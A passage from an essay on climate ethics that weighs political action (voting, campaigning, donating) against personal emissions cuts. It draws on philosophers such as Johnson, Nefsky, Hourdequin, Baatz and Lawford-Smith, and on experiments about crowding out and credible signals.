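Johnson considers a version of this objection, that organising an agreement only repeats the original problem because everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. He accepts that this temptation exists, but replies that organising avoids the two worst features of the commons. He argues that other users can't take the gains of a campaigner's work as they can take the grass a herder spares, and that the campaigner can talk freely with them.

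The ten herders from the opening example show what is right about this. If one of them holds back while the other nine overgraze, the group's loss falls from 10 to 9. If he persuades the others to adopt the fine, it falls to 0. So organising does more good on average than holding back if its chance of working is better than one in ten, which may not be hard to achieve in a group small enough to meet in person.

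With a million herders and the same figures for each animal, one herder's restraint still saves 1, while an agreement would save a million. Campaigning for the agreement is therefore expected to save as much as restraint if he has only a one in a million chance of bringing it about. But Johnson gives no reason to think that he has even that chance. Johnson's reply shows that other people won't automatically undo a campaigner's work, and leaves open whether her work has a large enough effect to matter.

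The point about spared grass is also less useful for the climate, because other users can't undo a person's emissions cuts any more easily than they can undo her campaigning. Her campaigning may be easier to undo, because it provokes opposition. Maltais notes that the companies and countries that gain most from burning fossil fuels have a strong incentive and the means to lobby against reform.

Johnson also says that voting, unlike a personal cut in emissions, "has a point because it is part of a collective effort". A critic can agree that a vote is part of a collective effort and still ask what it adds, since one vote will almost certainly not change whether the effort succeeds.

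### Fifty tonnes or half a tonne

The usual answer is that a tiny chance of a huge benefit can be worth as much as a small benefit that is certain. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Johnson compares restraint to a wager, though he thinks nobody can put numbers on it.

In an example with invented numbers, a proposed law would save 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Someone who campaigns for it for a year has a small chance of changing whether it passes. She could instead give up a flight and save 2 tonnes.

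| Her chance of tipping the law | Expected saving | Equivalent in flights forgone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 50 tonnes | 25 |
| 1 in 250 million | 2 tonnes | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | half a tonne | a quarter |

The break-even chance is 1 in 250 million. A campaigner could not tell from experience whether her own chance was above or below that.

The saving also depends on what would have happened without her. Suppose the law saves 20 million tonnes a year for 25 years, but would have passed a year later anyway. Then causing it to pass now saves only 20 million tonnes, and a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so has an expected saving of 2 tonnes, the same as skipping the flight. Campaigns can also backfire, whereas skipping a flight seldom risks raising emissions. If she has a 1 in 25 million chance of offending a crucial supporter and defeating the law, that reduces the original expected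 saving of 50 tonnes by 20.

By the same reasoning, abstaining also has some expected value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an airline cancels one flight for every 200 seats it fails to sell, and that each flight emits 400 tonnes. Most people who stay at home change nothing, but each has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a cancellation, so each saves 2 tonnes on average.

The philosopher Avram Hiller makes the corresponding argument about deaths. In Maltais's simplified version, two billion high emitters cause four billion deaths, in steps of 100,000. Each step takes the lifetime emissions of 50,000 people. One emitter therefore has a 1 in 50,000 chance of setting off 100,000 deaths, or an expected toll of two deaths. Maltais objects that nobody has shown that the climate responds to one person's emissions in this way. If that person emitted less, the same harm might just arrive very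 slightly later.

### Ballots and tipping points

Budolfson raises a similar objection, which Nefsky discusses. Even if one drive pushed emissions over a dangerous threshold, he argues, other people's emissions would have done so an instant later, so the driver made no real difference. Nefsky denies that the chaotic nature of weather defeats this objection, because an instant's delay is as likely to prevent harm as to cause it. She accepts a different reply. Global emissions may one day peak and then fall, and if the peak coincided with a threshold, other people's emissions would not have crossed it a moment later. Every drive would then have mattered, but she thinks this coincidence is highly unlikely.

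Someone who doubts that a single drive ever harms anyone can still believe that a single vote might decide an election, because voting stops at a fixed hour and the law defines exactly what counts as winning. If a candidate wins by one vote and one of their voters had stayed home, no later voter would have replaced them. This is the best argument I can see for a difference in kind between political action and restraint, but it covers only part of politics. A letter or a march has no fixed threshold, and a bill that narrowly fails this year may pass next year.

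However, a voter whose candidate is thirty points ahead may have better evidence that her vote makes no difference than a driver has that her drive makes none. The philosopher Gunnar Björnsson, in *On individual and shared obligations*, calls a range in which one more contribution changes nothing a "buffer zone". Voters can often tell from the polls that they are in one, but emitters cannot know whether they are in one for most of the harms they might cause.

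### What is one vote worth?

A week before the 2008 American presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that a single vote would decide it. Using state-by-state forecasts based on the latest polls, they took the probability that a candidate would need a given state to win and multiplied it by the probability that the vote there would be tied in that case. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average voter.

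If the hypothetical law had depended on that election, a vote in Colorado would have been worth 50 tonnes and an average vote about 8. These probabilities come from a model, and nobody can check them directly because ties are so rare. They also vary greatly from place to place. In an essay on voting, Gelman says that voting is rational in states like Ohio and Florida but may not be worth the time in Utah, Wyoming or Massachusetts, unless the voter cares about a local race or the national popular vote.

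The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted on Gelman's blog in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), gives a more general result. He assumes that the probability distribution over the vote share has a single peak, and then needs only the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning. He finds that in a single-level election whose result isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the decisive vote can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters.

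In an open race, voting for a law that would cut everyone's emissions does about as much good as cutting one's own emissions by the amount the law would require. Suppose ten million people vote on a law that would cut emissions by 5 tonnes for each of them, or 50 million tonnes in all. If each vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result, its expected saving is 5 tonnes. With a hundred million voters, the chance is ten times smaller but the total saving is ten times larger, so the expected saving is still 5 tonnes. Voting takes only an hour, while cutting 5 tonnes oneself might mean giving up two or three flights.

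*Want to make an impact on climate change?* (Wynes, 2021) describes how Wynes, Motta and Donner tried to measure what was at stake for the climate in Canada's 2019 federal election, which they chose because the leading parties had clearly different climate policies. Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *The Climate Impact of Your Vote* cites an analysis of the two main platforms, which found that by 2030 Canada would emit 100 million tonnes a year less under the Liberals than under the Conservatives. Wynes, Motta and Donner estimated the total saving, allowing for the possibility that later elections would undo the policies. According to Bloomberg's *Australia Voted for Climate Action. Here’s How Elections Impact Carbon Cuts* (2022), dividing this saving among everyone who voted gave 6.7 tonnes each. Crediting only people who had voted for a winning candidate in their district gave 34.2 tonnes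 each, which Wynes puts at 14 times the emissions from a year of driving.

Neither figure measures the difference that one vote made. Wynes and his co-authors divided up the saving much as a carbon calculator divides a plane's emissions among its passengers. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's objection to dividing up the total harm of climate change applies here too. The larger figure is also higher partly because it divides the saving among fewer people.

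The 6.7-tonne figure is more useful, because by Ord's reasoning it is roughly the expected value of a vote in an open national contest. But Canadians elect their legislators by district, so a vote was presumably worth more than that in some close districts and almost nothing in safe ones. Elected politicians may also fail to deliver what they promised. Bloomberg cites the 2020 American presidential election as too complicated to evaluate, because nobody could be confident that a president would get climate bills through Congress.

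### Donations, letters and marches

Wynes and his co-authors also studied donations to campaigns, using Washington State's 2018 ballot question on a carbon tax as their example. From earlier estimates of how much campaigns spend to gain a vote, they calculated that donations could have cut the state's emissions for about $7 a ton. Bloomberg reports that this was less than half the price of the cheapest carbon offsets they reviewed. But voters rejected the tax, so the donations people actually made to that campaign didn't bring it about. The $7 is an estimate of what such donations would achieve on average over many campaigns.

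Donors can easily do much worse than average. Wynes points to Amy McGrath, who raised over $80 million for a Senate race she had a 4% chance of winning. He attributes the donations to Democrats' dislike of her opponent, Mitch McConnell. He advises donors to look for close races between candidates who differ sharply on climate, preferably obscure races where a little advertising has a large effect.

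The effect of a letter is harder to estimate because it depends on several steps. Suppose the letter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing a legislator's vote, and that vote has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding whether the invented law passes. The letter then has a 1 in a million chance of saving 500 million tonnes, which is an expected saving of 500 tonnes. If both guesses are twenty times too high, the expected saving is 1.25 tonnes, less than skipping the flight would save.

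Field experiments can test parts of this chain. In *Can citizen pressure influence politicians’ communication about climate change?*, Wynes, Kotcher and Donner (2021) studied how pressure from citizens affects what politicians say. But a politician who talks more about the climate may still vote as before, so even a clear effect on communication would leave the later stages uncertain. The effect of joining a march is also hard to judge because there is no rule for how many marchers are enough.

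### Helping without making a difference

Even if campaigning did have a higher expected value than abstaining, judging actions by expected value might require too much campaigning. Nefsky raises this problem for emissions with two invented characters. Ms. Lavish has a heated indoor pool, flies constantly and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Nefsky stipulates that one of Green's trips emits as much carbon dioxide as one of Lavish's drives, so the two have the same expected harm. If they also give the same pleasure, then judged by expected value, both are wrong or neither is, although most people would criticise only Lavish.

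Campaigning raises the same difficulty. If an expected saving of 50 tonnes makes a year's campaigning compulsory, it is just as compulsory for someone who has campaigned for twenty years as for someone who has never started. Johnson avoids this by calling the duty to organise imperfect, and Nefsky also thinks the right account of climate obligations must treat them as imperfect.

In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) also questions whether an act must have a chance of making a difference to be worth doing. She describes a voter who thinks of her vote for Hillary Clinton as real progress towards a Clinton victory. If told that it will almost certainly make no difference, the voter is likely to retreat to other reasons, such as expressing support or doing her civic duty. Nefsky thinks the voter was right the first time, because a person can help to bring something about without making the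 difference between success and failure.

Cripps summarises three conditions for helping in this sense: the good outcome must be uncertain, it must depend partly on whether enough people act in the way the person is considering, and it must still be uncertain whether enough of them will.

Suppose a town council will keep a bus route if enough residents come to a meeting to defend it, but nobody, including the council, has a definite number in mind. If the hall is half full and people are still arriving, each new arrival helps, even if the council would have decided the same way without her. Someone who arrives after the council has promised to keep the route doesn't help.

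Johnson could use these conditions to defend his preference for politics. He thinks it is already settled that too few people will cut back to save a commons. If he is right, a person who cuts back isn't helping to save it, while a campaigner may be helping to bring about a law that could still pass or fail. But this defense works only if the outcome is averting the whole tragedy. If the outcome is keeping warming lower than it would otherwise be, cutting back can also count as helping, because nobody knows yet how many people will cut back or how much warming there will be.

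Nefsky's conditions give people reasons to act, but Cripps agrees with her that these reasons aren't automatically duties. Ruth could help the bus route, the carbon tax and many other worthwhile causes in this sense, and she can't have a duty to join them all. Cripps uses the four steps to choose among them. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, sets a stricter test, under which a person is obligated to contribute only if the prospect of helping to bring about the outcome is good enough and they can raise its probability by an appropriate amount. This makes the duty depend on probabilities again, which Nefsky's account of helping was supposed to avoid.

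Björnsson doubts that there is even much reason to help when helping makes no difference. In one of his examples, two people are trying to save a drowning man. A bystander could join them but is too weak a swimmer to improve their chances. Nearby, another man is about to reach the shore by himself, and the bystander could make his last few metres slightly easier. Björnsson thinks even that small benefit outweighs any reason to join the rescue, though joining could count as helping under Nefsky's conditions. If he is right, a campaigner can't defend herself just by saying that she took part.

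### A cat in a tree

Björnsson's own account starts from obligations that people share. In one example, some teenagers have chased a cat up a tree, and it takes at least two of them to put up the ladder. In his view, they share an obligation to get the cat down if doing so is morally important and would result, in the normal way, from all of them caring as much as morality can demand of them. Collins requires the group to be an agent with its own way of making decisions, but Björnsson does not, because the demand to care applies to each teenager.

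He applies this to climate change. If all affluent people cared as they should about the people it threatens, they would very probably do enough to reduce the danger significantly, so they share an obligation to reduce it. But the argument works only if people who care would act even though none of them can settle the outcome alone.

Björnsson relies mainly on expected value to explain why they would. He imagines a town of 35,000 people, of whom about 200 carry a gene that gives them a 50% risk of a fatal lung cancer. Someone can decide whether to expose the town to a chemical that raises the carriers' risk to 52%. Exposure would cause four more deaths on average, though nobody could say which victims would otherwise have lived. Exposing the town would plainly be wrong, so an act can be wrong because of its expected harm, even if no victim can be identified.

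Björnsson aims to show that activists' view of their obligations makes sense, but he doesn't defend several of its assumptions. The view faces a difficulty when others don't care. If only one teenager is willing to help, she has no individual obligation to get the cat down, because she can't do it alone, although she still shares the obligation with the rest. Björnsson thinks the climate case is more hopeful, since clean technology is improving and many people are already acting.

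His account doesn't rank politics above abstention. His examples of actions that require little sacrifice include giving weight to climate policy when voting in close elections, spreading information, offsetting one's emissions and choosing the greener of two similar options. He thinks caring about the victims would lead people to do all of these.

### In kind or in degree?

One person's effort to get a law passed and one person's restraint are both small contributions to something that depends on many others. The law itself differs in kind from uncoordinated restraint, because it can assure people that others will act and can make the unwilling contribute, but that doesn't mean one person's effort to pass it differs in kind from one person's restraint. However, someone who believes that a single drive has no chance of harming anyone can consistently think that a vote in an open election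 has expected value and that giving up the drive has none.

For everyone else, the difference is one of degree, and abstaining sometimes does more. Political action can potentially save far more emissions. Maltais estimates that the average person in a rich country will emit 126 tonnes of carbon over the rest of her life, or about 460 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is the most she could save by cutting her own emissions. An organiser with a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding whether the invented law passes would save an expected 5,000 tonnes. But few people are in that position, and someone who votes in a safe seat and signs an occasional petition may well do less for the climate than a neighbour who gives up one flight.

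## Must someone who campaigns for regulation still cut back?

Ruth could spend her five hours a week on the carbon tax campaign and still give up a flight, drive less and turn down her heating. In their original papers, Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong both left that up to her. Their critics think she has to cut back, either because she campaigns or because she uses more than her share of what the atmosphere can absorb.

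### Hourdequin and Johnson, 2010 to 2011

Marion Hourdequin opened an exchange with Johnson in 2010 by accepting his premise that people should work for a collective solution. She argued that anyone who is really committed to this will also act on it in private. In her view, a person of integrity makes certain commitments central to who she is and fits them together so that they don't conflict. Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, quotes her as calling it "odd and morally problematic" for a climate activist to be careless about her own emissions.

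Hedberg compares an activist who campaigns for regulation without cutting her own emissions to a plantation owner who argues for abolition while keeping slaves. But the planter harms the people he owns, and freeing them would end that harm whatever other planters did. If a Sunday drive changes nothing, the driver is more like Sinnott-Armstrong's taxpayer, who claims a tax break she wants abolished.

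Hourdequin's other argument draws on the Confucian idea that a person's relations with others make her who she is. People notice and interpret one another's conduct, so a choice about what car to drive is never wholly private. *Individual Responsibility for Environmental Degradation* (Miller 2016) quotes her as saying that people who buy hybrid cars rarely work out how long the fuel savings will take to repay the higher price, and that they buy them to make a statement and to talk about it with others. Hourdequin concludes that people may copy a neighbour's restraint, whereas in Johnson's model of the pasture they would take whatever the neighbour had spared.

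In his reply, *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), Johnson agreed that people are obliged to reduce their own emissions, but only to a limited extent and to support their primary obligation to organise. He still denied that anyone has to cut emissions to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Ruth emits 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the sustainable level is 2. If the farmers laugh at her gas guzzler when she asks them to support a carbon tax, Johnson's new position could require her to replace it, which would reduce her emissions to 12 tonnes. It wouldn't require her to cut the other 10 unless that also helped the campaign. Hedberg says Johnson retracted his earlier view, but the retraction is narrow. In 2003, Johnson had already listed showing sincerity as a reason to cut back, and he later treated cuts that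 help a campaigner as obligatory.

Hourdequin replied in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* that personal restraint can change the collective problem. Such problems are hard to solve when everyone behaves as traditional game theory assumes, but much easier when people want to cooperate and trust others to reciprocate. She concluded that people need moral norms of restraint and ought to follow them.

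The ten herders may illustrate what she has in mind. Suppose one holds back whatever the others do. Another will hold back once he sees one neighbour doing so, another once he sees two, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. One herder's restraint then spreads to all ten without any agreement. But if the herder who was waiting for one neighbour waits for two instead, nobody follows, and the herder who held back ends at minus 1.8. So restraint can solve the problem among people who are ready to reciprocate, but it may fail because of a small difference that nobody can see in advance. Johnson could add that the herders would discover this difference sooner by talking.

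By the end of their exchange, Johnson and Hourdequin both thought that Ruth has to cut back to some extent. They still disagreed about how much her cuts would spur others to act, which is largely a factual question, and about what the obligation depends on. According to Miller, Johnson thought that personal obligations apply only if they work towards collective action, while Hourdequin thought that they apply whatever the collective outcome. If nobody could see Ruth's chimney, Johnson would have little reason to ask her to burn less, but Hourdequin could still object that her fire conflicted with her campaign.

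### What integrity requires of a campaigner

Hedberg defends a more careful version of Hourdequin's argument. He argues that because people have a pro tanto obligation to work for a political solution and ought to live with integrity, they also have a pro tanto obligation to reduce their own emissions, unless they are already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect. This exception covers an activist who puts all her energy into the campaign, but probably not Ruth, with her five hours a week.

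Hedberg wants his argument to hold even if one person's emissions harm nobody, but he admits that restraint must contribute something to the solution. An atheist who campaigns for climate policy can decline to pray for the climate without lacking integrity, because she doesn't think prayer would help. Hedberg thinks restraint helps by making campaigners believable and giving others a model to follow. His argument therefore depends on restraint influencing other people, which Johnson and Hourdequin disagreed about. It also gives Ruth little reason to put out the fire that nobody can see, since doing so, like the atheist's prayer, seems to contribute nothing to the solution.

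Hedberg argues that a person should always try to cut her emissions a little more than she does now. She may weigh the climate against other things she values, and might fly across the country to see her family twice a year instead of three or four times. Only emissions that are unnecessary and serve none of her significant values are clearly impermissible. This keeps the duty manageable, but it favours people whose passions produce high emissions. Someone who has built her life around motor racing can weigh that value against the emissions from every lap, while someone who drives for mild amusement has no comparable value to weigh.

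People who believe in personal restraint may also need to act politically to be consistent. Hedberg cites an American survey in which 76% of respondents said it was important to walk or cycle instead of driving, though only 15% of them often or always did so. Only about 10% of Americans contacted a politician about climate change in a typical year. He therefore suggests starting from people's belief that they should live greener lives, then arguing that integrity requires them to act politically as well. He agrees with Johnson that political action matters more than personal restraint.

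Miller describes an argument by Dan Shahar that each person has a limited "activist budget" of time and resources, so someone who has spent hers on fighting poverty or easing animal suffering has no obligation to reduce her carbon footprint. This is a reasonable excuse for not making cuts that take real effort, but some cuts take almost none. Hedberg's example is setting an air conditioner to 75 degrees instead of 72, which may be uncomfortable for a few weeks but saves money.

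### Fair shares without a scheme

The argument from integrity starts from a person's political commitment. Placani derives a duty of restraint from emitters' shared responsibility for the harm, and the philosopher Christian Baatz derives one from fairness. In *Reply to my Critics*, Baatz argues that a person's emissions are wrong if they exceed her fair share and contribute to a harmful activity.

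On this account, a herder does wrong only if the total number of animals exceeds what the pasture can carry and he keeps more than his fair share. Suppose the pasture can carry 100 animals and each of the ten herders has a fair share of ten. A herder with fifteen does nothing wrong if his neighbours have chosen to keep so few that the total stays below 100. If the total rises above 100, every animal contributes to the damage, but a herder who keeps ten is still entitled to them.

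Baatz uses an example from Sabine Hohl to explain what it means to contribute. Three factories each release two units of poison into a river, and four units are enough to poison it. No factory could prevent the poisoning by stopping alone, since the other two would still release four units. But each factory is a necessary member of a pair that is enough to poison the river. Baatz therefore counts each factory's release as a causal contribution, even though it doesn't change the outcome.

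This lets him avoid the dispute about whether one person's emissions make a difference. But he accepts that all emissions contribute in this sense under present conditions, including those from a poor family's cooking fire. Whether an emission is wrong then depends on whether it exceeds a fair share. A critic can object that nobody has a fixed share until a scheme assigns one.

Cullity (2015) raises a related difficulty in *Acts, Omissions, Emissions*. If villagers ought to dig a well together but aren't doing so, none of them has to dig a hole the size of her share. Likewise, if eight people on a beach ought to launch a lifeboat together but don't, none of them has to row it alone in a circle. A person who refuses to join a common effort treats the others unfairly, but in these cases there is no effort to join. Cullity adds that smaller joint efforts may still deal with part of a large problem.

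Baatz can reply that an emitter, unlike someone who stays on the beach, is using up something that other people need. If governments later limit emissions, they will have to set a lower limit because of what people emit now, so some people will get a smaller allowance. Maltais makes the same point about the global emissions budget, the total that humanity can emit while keeping warming within a chosen limit. A tonne emitted before regulation uses up as much of the budget as a tonne emitted afterwards. Someone who plans to make up for her emissions later may also die before doing so.

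The philosopher Stijn Neuteleers objects that people's duties to promote and obey institutions are fairly clear, but their fair shares are very hard to determine. Baatz answers that nobody can say how much campaigning is enough either. He adds that people need some idea of fair shares to judge whether a proposed scheme is fair, so shares can't depend entirely on the scheme.

These are good replies to anyone who prefers the political duty because it is clearer. But Baatz also holds that a person should never exceed her fair share, and she can't reliably stay within it if she can't tell what it is. He concedes that this limit is very hard to determine and depends heavily on circumstances. The clear cases are at the extremes. A Sunday joyride is much harder to justify than a drive to see close friends, and a single person in a city can give up a car more easily than a family in the country.

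Baatz defines a person's fair share to include whatever emissions she needs for a decent life. If Ruth's town has no buses, she may need 6 tonnes a year, and that would be her fair share even though the sustainable level is 2. Everyone could therefore keep to a fair share while the climate continued to get worse. Duus-Otterström objects that people's interest in not being killed by climate change matters more than other people's interest in inessential activities. Baatz replies that morality rarely requires anyone to give up a decent life, even to save others. He also thinks most wealthy people could live decently on much lower emissions, and that many of them, perhaps including himself, blatantly fail to do so.

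Baatz argues that Ruth has to promote institutions and also keep to her fair share of emissions until those institutions limit total emissions. If she persuades the council to run buses, she will need fewer emissions for a decent life, so her fair share will shrink. Baatz and Voget-Kleschin (2019), in *Individuals’ Contributions to Harmful Climate Change*, again defend individual duties beyond promoting institutions and complying with them.

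### Costly signals and easy examples

Cripps includes emissions cuts in the political duty itself. Cuts can strengthen a social movement by encouraging others to cut back, or show that people are willing to accept regulation. They can also limit warming directly if enough people coordinate them. But Ruth has to weigh her cuts against what else she could achieve with the same effort, so the duty might require her to become vegan one year and spend her time on the farmers the next.

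Cripps draws on Holly Lawford-Smith's work on signals to explain how restraint can influence institutions. In *Unethical Consumption & Obligations to Signal*, Lawford-Smith (2015) considers a consumer who wants sweatshops or climate change to end but thinks nobody else would join her in acting. Others may be holding back for the same reason. Lawford-Smith argues that the consumer ought to signal a conditional commitment, which means showing that she will do her part if enough others do theirs.

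A signal that requires no sacrifice may not convince anyone. In one of Lawford-Smith's examples, a woman wears a T-shirt announcing that she is reducing her emissions. This seems impressive until an onlooker turns the corner and finds activists handing out the shirts for free. Paying more for ethically produced goods is better evidence of commitment. Asking a waiter about vegan dishes is also stronger evidence in a city with few vegan cafés than in one with many.

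Cutting back also has to be visible to work as a signal. Lawford-Smith notes that some moderate environmentalists eat vegan food at home and meat in restaurants, and she thinks they should do the opposite. On this view, Ruth has a reason to cycle to meetings but not to turn down the heating in an empty house.

Lawford-Smith expects the effects of signalling to grow exponentially, because people who respond to a signal go on to influence others. Growth is exponential only if each person brings in more than one other on average. If each brings in half a person on average, Ruth can expect to add a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of one extra person. That won't start a mass movement, but it may be enough to justify a small sacrifice.

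Cripps notices a tension between signalling to governments and setting an example to neighbours. A government needs evidence that people would accept real burdens, such as higher fuel prices, so large sacrifices are a better signal. Neighbours are more likely to copy a change that looks easy or enjoyable, such as cycling or going on holiday by train. Since large sacrifices may also be too much to require, Cripps thinks the duty is more likely to be to set easy examples. Even these can change what companies do, because shops stock more vegan food as more people eat it, which makes it easier for others to eat it too.

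The same tension can arise with a single neighbour, since Lawford-Smith's signals are meant for other consumers. If Ruth sells her car and walks everywhere, even in the rain, a neighbour may believe she is serious about the climate but decide he could never live like that. Her sacrifice may help persuade him to sign a petition for a carbon tax, but not to give up his own car.

Voting may partly replace cutting back as a way to show commitment. Maltais points out that people who vote green signal their willingness to share the burdens of climate policy with everyone else. They give up very little until the policy passes and everyone has to contribute. A government might learn more from a large green vote than from thousands of private sacrifices it never notices. But a single vote is weaker evidence of commitment than a private sacrifice, because the voter knows it probably won't bring about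 the policy.

### When no agreement is in prospect

Suppose the main parties in Ruth's country agree not to pass any climate law for ten years, and no treaty is in sight. She could organise something else, help victims directly or cut her own emissions after all.

Cripps's premises favour organising something else that would do more good, such as flood defences or a campaign to put pressure on companies. Lawford-Smith starts with individual consumers because states are failing to act, so her proposed obligation to signal would still apply during the deadlock. Hourdequin could likewise say that people most need norms of restraint when they don't yet trust one another enough to agree.

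Hedberg concedes that if political action were certain to fail, there would be no duty to pursue it, and his argument for restraint would fail too. He doesn't think failure is certain, and he also argues that people should act as if politics can work, because widespread resignation could itself cause the failure. But one person's resignation has very little effect on whether politics fails, so this reply faces the no-difference problem again.

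If organising, like lone restraint, had no reasonable prospect of success, Johnson's premises suggest that Ruth would no longer have a duty to organise, or to make the limited reductions meant to support organising. She would still have the general duty to promote the common good, which she could fulfil through direct help, such as sending money to people who have lost their homes.

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument against a duty to abstain never depended on whether a law was likely, so political deadlock gives him no new reason to condemn a Sunday drive. But he thinks parents may have to take over teaching if the government stops, and citizens might similarly have to take over the parts of climate policy they can carry out themselves, such as helping flood victims.

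Baatz and Maltais disagree most sharply about restraint. Baatz argues that people have to keep to their fair shares because institutions are lacking. Maltais accepts the argument from fair shares only if governments are reasonably likely to limit emissions. If they never do, nobody will get a smaller allowance because of what Ruth emits now, so he thinks she isn't treating anyone unfairly. He would still require her to vote green and to make beneficial cuts that involve little or no sacrifice, though he doesn't say how to identify them.

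Baatz could give up the claim about future allowances and still say that Ruth contributes to a harmful activity with emissions she isn't entitled to. Maltais would reply that her contribution is too small to matter morally. Their dispute then depends on how we judge cases like the three factories. Anyone who thinks that each owner has a reason to release less poison, even though the river will be poisoned anyway, should side with Baatz.

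Cullity argues that one person's emissions carry some risk of harm, which would make for a simpler case for restraint. If so, skipping a flight does the same expected good whether or not politics is deadlocked, while campaigning does less expected good as its chance of success falls.

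## What do experiments show about personal restraint and support for regulation?

Experiments can test Johnson's fear that people will practice personal restraint instead of acting politically, and Hourdequin's hope that others who see their restraint will follow it. Both could be right, since the two claims are about different people. Most experiments test only one claim, and many measure what people say in surveys rather than what they do.

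### Werfel's checklist

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign, setsuden, to save electricity. Roughly four years later, Seth Werfel, a Stanford graduate student in political science, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan for *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, half of them read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The rest either read about it without a checklist or read nothing about it. Werfel then asked whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions.

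People who had filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). The drop occurred regardless of political ideology. It's unclear whether the 13% means percentage points or a share of the other group's support. If half of the other group supported the tax, support in the checklist group would be 37% if the drop was in percentage points and about 44% if it was a share.

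Werfel varied whether people thought about the energy they had saved, not how much they had saved. So his main result shows that reminding people of their restraint can lower their support for a tax, but it doesn't show that restraint alone does. Someone who turns down her heating and forgets about it might support the tax as much as before.

He also sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes had turned furthest against government action since their earlier answers. This fits his explanation that people oppose further measures when they feel they have done enough. But the group is small, and people who tick many boxes may also differ from the rest in other ways.

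Some of his other results fit that explanation less well. A checklist with a single very easy action had no effect on support for the tax. But people who ticked a box saying they thought recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support it, even though agreeing with a statement isn't an environmental action. This effect was largest among people who said they cared most about the environment, which should worry Johnson, since a campaign would presumably recruit from this group. Werfel himself warned against applying his findings to someone who has spent her life living greenly and advocating government action. His findings therefore give little reason to think that Ruth would leave the carbon tax campaign if she gave up a flight.

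An experiment in New Zealand had a similar result. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties. Some first read about how individuals could help the climate by saving energy and reducing waste. They were less supportive of climate policy in farming than those who read nothing. The published paper, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), notes that national policy could often reduce emissions more than household measures could, so even a small loss of support could matter.

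However, *Moderating spillover* found that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy. It did so only when the policy seemed to place its costs on individuals rather than industry. This may help reconcile the results, because people may expect to pay a carbon tax themselves. Someone who has already put up with a cold house may feel that she has done her share, but that gives her no reason to object to a rule that makes power companies pay.

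Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting green behaviour as a step towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. A campaign could do this by telling people what their savings have achieved and what still requires legislation, instead of congratulating them on doing their part.

### A cheap measure next to a tax

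People may also drop their support for an expensive policy when a painless one is available, even if they have taken no personal action. Six survey experiments tested this with pairs of policies. The climate pair was a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a green default, which enrols households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opt out.

In the first experiment, 201 online participants imagined they were policymakers. Among those who could only adopt the tax or do nothing, 70% adopted it, compared with 55% of those who could also choose the default, alone or with the tax. Later experiments repeated the comparison or asked people to decide on the default before the tax.

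| Participants | Support for the tax alone, or when it came first | Support when the default was also on offer, or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online, with the tax's burdens emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online, with the tax's burdens emphasised | 45% | 26% |
| 409 online | 61% | 43% |
| 321 alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
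| 379 online | 70% | 60% |

Support fell every time, though three of the drops (9, 8 and 10 points) could plausibly be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the green default with a default for retirement savings, 44% of participants supported the carbon tax whether or not the default was included. The default reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

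The last experiment also tested ways to prevent the drop. Among people who decided on the default first, 60% supported the tax. Support rose to 72% when the researchers explained that the default would have only a small effect on total emissions, and to 73% when they explained that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. About 80% still supported the default in each case.

These participants gave up nothing, so the experiments support Johnson's fear about restraint only by analogy. They suggest that people welcome any reason to think a painful measure is unnecessary, and personal restraint could give them one. They also suggest that telling people frankly how little the painless measure does could counter this effect.

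### Organisers with panels on their own roofs

The best evidence for Hourdequin's side comes from Solarize CT, a programme that promoted rooftop solar panels in Connecticut between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador" who encouraged other residents to buy panels at a group price. Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, studied 58 towns with 1.4 million residents. Ambassadors who installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than those who did not. In a near-final draft of the same paper, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues put the difference at 38% across 56 towns. Both versions found an effect in the same direction, but its size is less certain.

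An enthusiastic ambassador might both buy panels and recruit more neighbours, even if having panels did nothing to persuade them. To account for this, the researchers used only the differences in installation that came from whether an ambassador's roof was suitable. An ambassador with a shaded roof couldn't install panels however keen she was, and the shade probably had nothing to do with her enthusiasm. In this analysis, ambassadors with panels still recruited more neighbours.

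Kraft-Todd and colleagues then tested why. In one experiment, 200 online participants read an appeal from an ambassador and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to install panels. The average was 5.1 if the ambassador had installed panels and 4.0 if he hadn't. In a second experiment, 399 participants also imagined overhearing the ambassador's private opinion. The average was 4.9 if he had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.5 if he had panels but privately thought they weren't worthwhile.

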